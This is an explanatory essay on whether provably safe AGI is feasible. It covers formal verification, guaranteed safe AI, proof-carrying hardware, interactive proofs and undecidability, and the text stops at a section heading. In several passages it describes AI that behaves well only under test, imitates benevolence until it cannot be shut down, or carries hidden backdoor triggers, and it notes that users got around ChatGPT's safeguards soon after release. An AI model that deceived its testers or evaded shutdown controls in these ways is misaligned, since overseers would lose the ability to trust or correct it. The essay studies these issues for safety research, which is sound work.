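# Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence: Is It Feasible, and Is a Long Attempt Justified?

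## What does it mean to say that an AGI is provably safe?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. A provably safe AGI would be one with a mathematical proof that it will not cause certain harms. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system, but some researchers argue that developers should not build AGI without such a proof. They worry most about superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks, because people might not get a chance to correct a mistake in it.

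People use "provably safe" in at least three senses, and they are easier to tell apart with a piece of ordinary software in view.

### A small program and its proof

Imagine the software in an insulin pump. It receives a request for some whole number of units and decides how many the pump delivers:

```
if request > 10:
    deliver 10
else:
    deliver request
```

The maker wants the pump never to deliver more than 10 units at a time. Stated mathematically, the requirement is that for every whole number that could be requested, the delivered dose is at most 10. A precise written requirement like this is called a specification. Because it defines which behaviour is acceptable, it is also a safety specification, though a very modest one.

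The proof has two cases. If the request is greater than 10, the program delivers 10, which is at most 10. Otherwise, it delivers the request itself, which is also at most 10. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so a few lines of reasoning cover infinitely many inputs.

Formal verification is proof written in a language so exact that a computer can check each step. A small, trusted program called a proof checker does this. It needs no ingenuity, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking it to confirming that the thing in your hand is a needle. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, puts the size of a checker at about 300 lines of Python. This matters for AGI because people could accept a proof from a source they do not trust, including an AI, so long as they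 trust the checker and have read the specification.

A system can meet its specification and still be dangerous. A pump that delivers 10 units whatever the request satisfies "never more than 10", but it could kill a patient who needed one unit. The maker can add that the dose must never exceed the request, but a pump that delivers nothing meets both requirements. A few more requirements would probably be enough for a pump, but it is much less clear when the list would be complete for a system that can act on anything. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proving a program harmless to the rest of the world requires first writing down all the ways in which it could do harm.

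### Why testing cannot do the same job

Testing the pump on some requests cannot prove that it never gives a dose above 10. It could give doses of 10 or less for requests of 0, 4, 10, 11 and 5,000, yet still contain a forgotten line of code that delivers the full amount when the request is exactly 7,316. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) said that testing is a very effective way to reveal bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He proposed developing the program and its proof together, so that the needs of the proof shape the program.

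The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that the rule has an exception when a function has only finitely many inputs, because trying all of them amounts to a proof. This is practical only when the number of inputs is small enough. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, which a computer can work through. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which would take some 10²² years to test at a billion per second. An AGI that reads documents and remembers earlier conversations would have vastly more possible inputs than that.

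Testers of AI systems therefore check only a sample of cases, which can miss failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper also cites work showing that someone could give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect.

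Sampling supports statistical claims, but weaker ones than it seems to. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If the true rate were exactly one in a million and failures were independent, the car would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about three million miles without a failure. The inference also no longer holds when conditions change, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them.

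Testing an AGI is also harder than testing a car because an AGI that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during the test. More testing of the same kind would not reveal this, and neither would better statistics, since the statistics are valid only if the tested situations resemble the real ones.

### Three senses of "provably safe"

In its strongest sense, "provably safe" would mean that an AGI is certain to do no harm in the real world, which no proof can establish. The people who say so have mostly been those who favour proofs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, explained why with examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption scheme could also factor large numbers, so people called the scheme "provably secure". But nobody had proved that factoring is hard, and Ronald Rivest then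 noticed that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message, which Rabin's formal requirements did not cover. Other security proofs have contained plain errors. A digital signature scheme from 2007 rested on a four-page proof with a mistake in it, and other researchers broke the scheme two years later. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) concludes that two doubts always remain, whether the specification captures everything that people care about and whether the proof is free of error. Checking the proof by computer greatly reduces the second doubt but does not address the first.

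In a more modest sense, "provably safe" means proved safe under stated assumptions. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the pump, φ includes the assumption that the cartridge holds insulin of the usual strength. If a nurse loads a concentrate five times as strong, the theorem is still true, but the patient gets an overdose. The requirements ψ can also be wrong. Russell and colleagues use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which does best by repeatedly emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. They distinguish verification, or whether a system meets its formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?"),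 from validity, or whether those were the right requirements ("Did I build the right system?"). A proof answers only the verification question. Nobody can prove that a specification is good, because "good" has no separate formal definition to prove it against.

In the remaining sense, the theorem puts a small upper bound on the probability that the system violates its specification. Deriving this bound requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier, which establishes, by proof or by a bound on probability, that the system meets its specification relative to that model. Dalrymple and colleagues call the family of approaches that combine these elements guaranteed safe AI. They illustrate how the bound can account for errors in the world model. Suppose a proof shows that a system keeps to its specification for *n* steps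 according to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system will keep to the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% over a thousand steps, but only 37% over a million.

The formula is useful mostly because it shows that the proof establishes everything except ε, which is an empirical judgement about how good the model is. Where the uncertainty is Knightian, meaning that no well-founded probability can be given to it, there may be no defensible value for ε. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept as a guarantee an estimate of the upper bound that approaches a correct one as the computer does more work, which is much less than most people would understand by "guaranteed".

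### From Friendly AI to the "Scary Idea"

The demand for proof grew out of an older idea that the Singularity Institute called "Friendly AI". The short introduction *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) explained this as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. In the same year, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the design features that such a mind would need. By the end of the decade the Institute had a narrower definition. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while the system improves itself.

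Proof entered the discussion as a way to ensure stability. An AI that rewrites itself might make a million changes to its own code, and none of them can be allowed to be catastrophic. If each change independently had a 99.9999% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them would be safe is the same 37% as before. In a 2005 mailing-list comment, which MIRI later reprinted, Yudkowsky argued that mathematical proof avoids this problem, because a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the underlying axioms are consistent.

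The Institute also hoped to prove less than its critics tended to assume. Yudkowsky and colleagues accepted that nobody can guarantee the results of an agent's actions in the world, but they thought it might be possible to guarantee what the agent is trying to do. They wrote that inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue could not establish that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but might well establish that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Guaranteed safe AI is more ambitious because it uses the world model to extend its guarantees to effects outside the machine.

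The best-known early attack came from Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who was one of the Institute's advisers and whose open-source AGI project, OpenCog, it had helped to fund in 2008. By 2010, commenters on his blog were telling him that building AGI without a proof of Friendliness was much the same as killing everyone. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) called their view the Scary Idea and defined it as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end for the human race.

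Goertzel complained that hardly anyone explained what "provably" meant in "provably safe AGI". He guessed that it might mean "an AGI whose safety is implied by mathematical arguments together with assumptions" that some responsible party believes reasonable. Under this definition, somebody has to judge the assumptions, and he wondered whether that would be the great majority of scientists or the Institute itself.

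He could find no clear statement of the argument for the Scary Idea, so he pieced it together from what people around the Institute had told him. The argument is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift from them. An AGI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to undergo a "hard takeoff", improving itself too fast for anyone to intervene. Unless the design is provably Friendly, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

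Goertzel found the point about random minds plausible but doubted the rest. He wrote that human values have changed continually and taken many forms, which suggests that they are fairly robust. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong sense of the odds of different outcomes if an apparently friendly but unproven system did take off. He suspected that these odds depend on many features of the AGI, which researchers would identify over the coming years and decades by experimenting with early systems and building theories from the results. Goertzel insisted that showing that something frightening is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

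Goertzel returned to the subject in a debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). He stood by his essay and added what is probably a better objection, that the odds for a random mind are irrelevant because nobody proposes to build one. Developers would give a system goals that look friendly and a roughly human-like architecture, and then raise it among people. Muehlhauser conceded that although the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute, nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction.

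The objection refutes the random-mind premise as people were using it, but it leaves open whether goals that look friendly are friendly. Goertzel planned to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment, so that humanity could decide on the next step using a tested theory. The weakness of such testing is that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence for as long as it was weak enough for people to shut down, as Yudkowsky and colleagues had already warned. Neither side had evidence that could settle the question in 2012, and the claim of near-certain extinction went well beyond what anyone had shown.

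Goertzel also doubted that provable safety was feasible, however dangerous AGI might be. He argued that any proof about a physical machine depends on current physics, which scientists may revise, and that "safety" is too nebulous to turn into an exact goal. He thought his own design, GOLEM, might lead to a provably safe AGI, but it would need far too much computation to be practical. He strongly suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing resources would have to be unpredictable to some degree. He based this on neuroscience and his own design work, and did not claim to have proved it.

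### The argument for a long attempt

One can reject the Scary Idea and still think that research on provable safety is worth doing. Russell and colleagues compare research on making AI robust to home insurance: the chance of a fire need only be non-negligible to justify a modest premium. Decades of work by many talented people is a larger premium, however, and needs a fuller argument. That argument consists of four claims:

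1. Provable safety for AGI is out of reach now.
2. Nobody has shown that it is impossible.
3. A long attempt to achieve it, lasting decades if need be, is worth what it costs.
4. An agreement not to build AGI cannot take the place of that attempt.

Few people dispute that the goal is out of reach today. Dalrymple (2023) begins *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which set out a research area for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), by acknowledging that no one yet knows a technical way to ensure that powerful AI systems interact with the real world as intended.

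Many things that nobody has shown to be impossible will never happen, so the lack of an impossibility result for provably safe AGI only leaves the question open. Whether the attempt is justified depends on the odds of success, what the research would yield if it fell short, and whether a proof would arrive before somebody built an AGI without one.

Both sides of the 2010 quarrel already doubted that agreements could hold AGI back. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected a restrictive global treaty to be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and competitive advantages. Goertzel was sure that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress, and took this as a reason to build AGI. If nobody can hold AGI back, a proof that takes forty years may come too late to matter, so advocates of a long attempt seem to need at least some of the restraint that they say the world cannot count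 on.

Researchers disagree widely about when, if ever, provably safe AGI will be possible. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that it will soon be technically feasible, with AI writing the programs and finding the proofs. The ARIA paper argues that researchers will "eventually" be able to build world models good enough to support provable safety, and should therefore start now. Goertzel doubted that any practical design would ever qualify. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds that the goal is impossible in principle.

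## How would a provably safe AGI be built?

Designs for a provably safe AGI differ mainly in what the proof is about. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof about the AI's own software. Dalrymple and colleagues would leave the AI as it is and prove something about the actions it proposes. Of two less developed proposals, one relies on questioning the AI and the other on giving it the right goal.

### Software that comes with its own proof

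In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, an AI first discovers how to do something, usually by training a neural network (a large web of numerical weights that training adjusts). AI tools then rewrite what the network has learned as proof-carrying code, which is software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. Finally, hardware around the world runs only software with such a proof.

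The computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for modest properties such as type safety, which stops a program from treating a piece of text as a number, for example. In the insulin pump example, the maker would ship the program together with the two-case proof that no dose exceeds 10 units, and the pump would run a proof checker before starting the program. If someone had changed `deliver 10` to `deliver 20`, the proof would no longer fit the program, and the pump would not start it. The hospital would not need to know or trust whoever wrote the program. Checking would add little overhead, since the operating system could record which programs had passed and check each one only once.

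Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four jobs: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing code to meet it, and proving that the code does so. They would have AI do all of these except the specification, which people would write with AI helping to spot omissions. People would also have to write the proof checker, because an untrustworthy AI could write one that accepts anything.

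This division of labour depends on proofs being much harder to find than to check. A proof is a string of symbols, and even with only two symbols there are 2ⁿ possible strings of length *n*, which is about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100. A checker reads only one string, so doubling the length of a proof roughly doubles the time needed to check it, but squares the number of candidates a blind search would consider.

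A good prover narrows its search by breaking a proof into parts. If it can split a proof of length 100 into two halves of length 50 and look for each separately, it faces about 2 × 10¹⁵ candidates instead of 10³⁰. Programmers do something similar when they divide a large program into small functions and have an argument for why each one works. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that AI could not yet do this well enough for their purposes, but it has improved a great deal since. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

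Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the most controversial part of the plan is that the deployed system would generally not be a neural network. They consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification, and they argue that little would be lost. Neural networks learn well because a small change to the weights makes a small change in performance, so training can improve a network gradually, whereas a small change to an ordinary program usually breaks it. But once learning is over, a network is only one way of carrying out a computation, and ordinary software might do the same job as efficiently.

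That may be right about speed, but it assumes that the network's knowledge can fit into a program that a prover can handle. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that older methods beat neural networks at some basic tasks, such as estimating values between known data points. But those tasks are much simpler than holding a conversation or running a laboratory, and the two have no example of a large network's abilities being preserved when it is translated into such a program.

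They suggest two ways to translate what a network has learned into code. A language model could write down its own skill as code, much as a physicist turns a feeling for how things fall into an equation. They admit that this may require AGI-level intelligence, in which case the safe version would arrive only after the unsafe one. Alternatively, a separate AI with access to every weight could work out what the network computes and express that as code. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. It wouldn't rely on the network's own account of its skill, but in 2023 the field was still very small and people did most of the work by hand.

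### Hardware that runs nothing else

Proof-carrying code doesn't protect against an AI that someone runs without a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose provably compliant hardware, meaning devices that are each proven to meet their own specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU (the kind of chip that trains and runs most advanced AI) that runs only proof-carrying code.

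Such secure hardware would take the form of "provable contracts", which check whether an action complies with a formal specification before it takes place. The idea extends "smart contracts", blockchain programs that complete a transaction automatically when certain conditions hold, to physical machines such as drones, robots and factories. Provable contracts are supposed to make a breach physically impossible, whereas ordinary contracts rely on people's fear of the courts.

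A provable meta-contract controls how people create or change other contracts. It might set out a voting procedure for updating them, or require all of them to obey local law. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine one at the top that encodes basic human values. If a new virus appeared and health authorities wanted every DNA synthesis machine to stop making its genes, a lower-level meta-contract would determine who had to approve the change to the machines' contracts.

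All this depends on the hardware resisting attack. Tegmark and Omohundro propose surrounding important chips with sensors that detect tampering and wipe the cryptographic keys the device needs. They accept that an attacker with enough energy could still destroy any device. The aim is for a damaged device to stop working instead of obeying the attacker, although an attacker who only wants to disable it could exploit this.

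They would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to GPUs, chip factories and their supply chains. Some specifications would be fairly easy to write because they do not mention harm. For example, a chip could work only within a certain area or until a certain date. It could also need a steady supply of digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut down an AI by withholding them.

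A plot would have to get past all of these checks. In one scenario that Tegmark and Omohundro discuss, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA, and spread it with drones. With provable contracts throughout, the design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans, the GPUs would not run uncertified design software, the synthesis machine would not make the DNA, and the drones would not take off. But this works only if nearly every maker of powerful hardware takes part, so Tegmark and Omohundro want a mandatory global standard, which would itself require a very demanding agreement.

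Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI, partly on logical grounds. Gödel's completeness theorem says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every model, meaning every structure that satisfies the axioms. Because real computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find it. This is correct for an exactly described finite machine. But a machine could be safe even though the shortest proof of its safety is too long for any computer to store. The lack of a *known* proof is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that there is a flaw.

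### A verifier between the AI and the world

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, which treats their plan as one of a family of approaches. In the central version of the framework, a verifier checks an AI's output against a world model and a safety specification, and the output takes effect only if the verifier approves it. Because the guarantee comes from this check, the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands.

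Dalrymple and colleagues include two further conditions in their definition of guaranteed safe AI. The specification must encode how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model must cover every possible future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

They also give a formal version:

- A policy π takes everything that the AI has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
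- A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI then observes.
- A safety specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a score ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1.
- A verifier *V* computes or estimates this score, possibly as a range.

The system qualifies if *V*(π, *m*) falls within some permissible set. For example, if the score is the probability of avoiding a disaster over the next year, the permissible set might be all values above 0.999999.

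The world model returns a *set* of distributions to represent Knightian uncertainty. Where nobody can defend a single probability, the model can include all the candidates, and a cautious verifier must then show that the system is acceptable under each one. Dalrymple and colleagues would handle human behaviour similarly. They doubt that anyone could write a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, so the world model would describe a range of possible human actions, and the specification would have to hold for all of them.

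The score has an upper limit to remove the incentive to keep raising it. The robot vacuum empties itself onto the floor because it can always increase its score. If its specification is only that the floor should be clean by noon, it can satisfy this completely, and doing more won't raise its score.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

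| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | Ordinary language, with a black-box AI to interpret it | A standard set of tests |
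| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomly varied tests from a template |
| 4 | Simplified models with a proof that they are faithful to the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | An automated search for failures that looks only at inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | An automated search that also uses the AI's internal states |
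| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where problems seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on how much remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
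| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Levels with the same number are not equivalent across columns, and a high level may be harder to reach or suit only certain problems. A level 5 world model works only for specifications that hold whatever the world is like, such as the rule that the pump's program never outputs a number above 10, and so cannot be used for "the patient survives". A single system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

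Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10 for strong guarantees. Their definition also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit, which belong to levels 6 and 7, but these have little practical value if nobody can tell how far the search has progressed. Level 10 is useful but not essential where a proof checker can read the proof. The lowest levels in the other columns cannot support a guarantee, however good the verifier is. If the specification is only what a panel of judges feels, there is nothing exact to verify, and a proof relative to a black-box simulator is only as trustworthy as the simulator, which nobody can inspect.

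Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. For messier settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write them as probabilistic programs, which include chance events and which people can read and correct. Another option is to learn a distribution of theories from data. This could make the system less likely to be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, a common fault of machine learning. The theories that fit the data would often disagree about a new case, and the system could treat that disagreement as a warning. The exact calculation takes far too much computation, so the system would have to approximate it.

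The proofs would also take an enormous amount of expert labour. Dalrymple and colleagues think an AI could do most of this work without being dangerous itself. It would learn only mathematics and computer science, and could only add proved facts to a library, so it would know little about the outside world and have no direct way to affect it. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, Britain's Safeguarded AI programme supports teams in formal verification and related fields.

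### The example of a DNA synthesis machine

DNA synthesis machines make strands of DNA to order. Researchers use the strands to develop medicines, but someone could also use them to make a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues use such a machine as one of their examples, and it shows how quickly the difficulty grows as the specification becomes more ambitious.

In the modest version, the specification is that the machine never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens. This is a hand-written rule for a limited property, or level 3. The world model needs little more than the fact that the machine makes the sequence in the order. The verifier has to prove that the software compares every order with the list and stops if there is a match. This proof is more complicated than the one for the insulin pump but of the same kind. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this version as relatively easy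 to achieve. However, it doesn't stop a customer from obtaining a dangerous variant that is not on the list.

In the ambitious version, the machine must reject any sequence that people could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other things that damage human health. It must also accept sequences that could benefit health, so it cannot reject every order. The world model therefore has to describe how a molecule's structure relates to disease. Perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, and people can learn that only by observation.

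The AI in this example is a "bioengineering agent" that verifies, for each sequence, whether the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Suppose that the limit is one in a million, and that three theories in toxicology fit the evidence so far. For a certain sequence, the theories imply risks of one in a billion, one in ten million and one in ten thousand. If there is no good basis for deciding how likely each theory is, a cautious agent has to use the highest estimate, so it rejects the order. If an experiment then refutes the most pessimistic theory, the same agent will accept the same order, so the guarantee's reliability depends on how good the biology is.

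The specification also needs a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. If the default is good health, making a strand of DNA is harmful when people fall ill who would have stayed healthy had the machine rejected the order. Somebody has to choose the default, and the right choice is not obvious for an experimental drug that saves some patients and injures others. Dalrymple and colleagues write that using this definition in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

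The requirement to cover all relevant effects is also hard to meet. A customer could order ten harmless fragments from ten different machines and join them together at home. Every order would pass if the world model included only what happens inside one machine. To catch the problem, the model would have to describe what people might do with DNA, and no one has a complete account of that. One of the main disputes about the framework is whether any world model can be good enough.

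Dalrymple and colleagues propose some protection against a faulty world model. The system could watch for observations that the model does not predict and switch the AI off when it finds any. A DNA synthesis machine can simply stop, but a moving car needs a trustworthy backup controller to bring it safely to a halt. Approval could also expire after a fixed time, so that the verifier would have to establish safety only for a short period. This is easier, but small risks still add up over many renewals unless the monitoring catches the errors in between.

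### Questioning a stronger prover

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) starts from the worry that people will have to judge an AGI far more capable than they are. Computer scientists have studied a similar situation since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier asks a stronger prover a series of random questions, and the answers would soon expose a false claim.

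Carlson borrows an example from a textbook by Sanjeev Arora and Boaz Barak. The verifier is colour-blind and holds two wallets that look identical to her. The prover tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts the wallets behind her back, switches them or not at random, then shows them again and asks him which is which. If he can see a difference in colour, he always answers correctly. If the wallets are the same colour, he can only guess, and he has an even chance of being caught each time.

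His chance of surviving *k* rounds by guessing is therefore 2⁻ᵏ. This is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds, about 1 in a million after 20, and about 1 in 10³⁰ after 100. The verifier still cannot tell red from green, but she has excellent evidence that they differ.

A prover whose claim is false has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of passing all 100 rounds. Carlson stresses that this is not the chance that a system that passes is unsafe, since the system either is safe or is not.

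To use this method on an AGI, researchers would have to choose a property such as alignment with human values, represent it mathematically, and find an interactive proof that works for that representation. They would also need a good source of random numbers, so that the AGI could not predict the questions. Carlson bases the method on Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers. If a number is not prime, each random trial has at least a three in four chance of detecting this, so 50 trials reduce the chance of error to at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

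Rabin could prove that three-in-four figure, but nobody has proved a comparable one for unsafe AGIs. Carlson suggests testing randomly chosen behaviours for safety. An AGI that did something terrible in one situation in a trillion would pass 100 such tests with a probability of about 99.99999999%. The error halves with each round only if a deceiver has at most an even chance of passing each round, and random testing of behaviour does not ensure that. Without a theorem that does, Carlson's method has the same limits as ordinary testing.

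Carlson proposes representing behaviour mathematically by giving each basic rule and step in the AI's control system its own prime number. The number for a behaviour is the product of the primes along the path that leads to it. In a cartoon robot's control system, the path to a step labelled "Is task ethical?" gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. The ethics step is number 31, so anyone can confirm that the path includes it by checking that 558 divides by 31 with no remainder. The arithmetic cannot show whether the robot answers the question correctly, because the representation treats the contents of each step as a black box. Carlson concedes that people cannot currently describe ethics precisely enough, in general, to turn it into axioms.

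Detecting tampering is a more convincing use. People could agree on an ethics module, store a reference copy, and later check it against the copy an AGI presents for inspection. For certain simple kinds of program, a verifier can convert both copies into polynomials and compare their values at random points. If the programs behave differently, the values will probably differ, and repeating the test makes the chance of missing a difference as small as one wants. This method is backed by a theorem and establishes that the module is unchanged, which is useful if the module was good originally.

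Verifiers could also question several AGIs that cannot communicate with each other, as detectives interview suspects separately. Comparing the answers makes it harder for any of them to adapt a lie to the questions. Carlson hopes that people could eventually verify the first generation of AGI and that each generation would then verify the next, but calls this a "weak proof" of safety because "safe" has no precise definition. Carlson concludes that these methods are necessary but not sufficient for human safety. "Necessary" seems too strong, since nobody has ruled out the alternatives.

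### Starting from the right goal

Aaron Turner, who has worked on AGI since 1985 and runs a small non-profit laboratory, BigMother.AI, begins by asking what an AGI should want. Researchers often divide this problem into outer alignment (how to state a goal that captures what people want) and inner alignment (how to build an agent that pursues the stated goal). In *Gold-Standard AGI* (2026), Turner offers a solution to outer alignment for superintelligent systems.

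The proposal combines a final goal, which Turner calls TTQ, with a list of properties that a system must have before anyone gives it that goal. In *TTQ* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, Turner says that an agent with this goal would always strive to act in line with a maximally fair combination of the idealised preferences of all human beings, living or future. Idealised preferences are the ones people would hold if they were rational, well informed and free to make up their own minds.

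Turner (2025), in *TTQ*, compares the method to hiring a babysitter. Parents write the instructions, then work out what sort of person could follow them properly. They look for such a person, check that the candidate is suitable, and only then hand over the instructions. Similarly, developers would write the final goal, work out what properties an agent must have for the goal to work as intended, build a superintelligence with those properties but no goal, and then add the goal.

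The result is that if the goal-less system has the required properties, adding TTQ produces an agent that forever strives for what is best for humanity. As with Friendly AI, the claim is only about what the agent tries to do.

Most of the engineering is still to do. Someone has to build the goal-less superintelligence and establish that it has the right properties, and the solution does not cover inner alignment. To show that the requirements could be met, Turner briefly outlined a possible system called BigMom in 2025. It would combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning and would not rely on a large language model. The abstract of *Gold-Standard AGI* calls the remaining problem "much easier" than building an aligned agentic superintelligence directly, and gives no estimate of how long it would take. It may be easier, but the problem Turner compares it with seems impossible.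 Testing whether a superintelligence has the right properties is difficult for the same reasons as testing any other AGI. The babysitter comparison does not help much here, since parents can judge a babysitter largely because they are as clever as the babysitter.

### What the designs assume

Tegmark and Omohundro assume that an AI's skills can be written as readable software. Guaranteed safe AI instead requires people to write down how the relevant part of the world works. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this may be easier, because the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and the axioms of geometry are simpler than a program that proves theorems from them well. They add that whether it is easier may vary by field.

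Chess and geometry are favourable examples, though, because people made up the rules and know all of them. Nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body. An AI that could predict which DNA sequences are dangerous would have learned something about biology that people had not written down. Translating that knowledge into readable form would amount to writing much of the world model, so in fields like this the two approaches face nearly the same task.

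The designs also differ in what has to exist before the safety guarantee does. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to start with a specialised theorem-proving AI, which would be useful long before anyone built an AGI. Carlson's design needs an existing AGI to answer questions, so Carlson proposes keeping it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, until it passes. Turner's design needs a superintelligence that does nothing dangerous before it is given a goal. Tegmark and Omohundro's design might also need an AGI first, if translating a network's skills requires one. A design that creates the dangerous system before proving it safe has to rely on containment until then, a period the proof does not cover.

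None of the proofs would restrain a developer who chose not to use them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a technical solution is not enough unless people adopt it globally, but they mostly leave that problem to others. Tegmark and Omohundro address it by making the hardware enforce the rules. This makes their plan the most complete, but it also requires the most global cooperation, because any factory able to make powerful chips without the checks would provide a way around it.

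## Do theorems about computation rule it out?

All of these designs assume that a proof of safety exists. Some computer scientists argue, based on theorems about computation, that no such proof can exist. The theorems are correct, so the dispute is over whether they apply to an AGI whose designers set out to make it provably safe.

### Why no program can detect all harm

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved an equivalent result in 1936. Suppose an algorithm is meant to answer this question for every program. We can write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code, then loops forever if the algorithm predicts it will stop and stops if the algorithm predicts it will run forever. The algorithm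 is wrong about this program, and the same method works against any other algorithm.

The argument about harm builds on this result. Take any program M that cannot itself affect the outside world, and put it in front of a harmful instruction to the insulin pump:

```
run M
deliver 1,000 units
```

1. If M stops, the pump goes on to the second line and kills the patient.
2. If M never stops, the pump never reaches the second line and does nothing.
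3. The combined program is therefore harmful exactly when M stops.
4. An algorithm that could recognise harm in every program could therefore tell, for every M, whether M stops.
5. No algorithm can do that, so no algorithm can recognise harm in every program.

The same argument applies to any other harmful act, not just an overdose. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is more general. It states that every property of what a program computes is undecidable, unless all programs have the property or none do. It doesn't apply to properties of the program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which are easy to check.

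The programs that cause trouble can be short and easy to read. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one with only a few lines of code. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether this program is safe, because it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have been trying to prove that since the eighteenth century. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any test that is practical to run.

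### From harmful programs to uncontrollable AI

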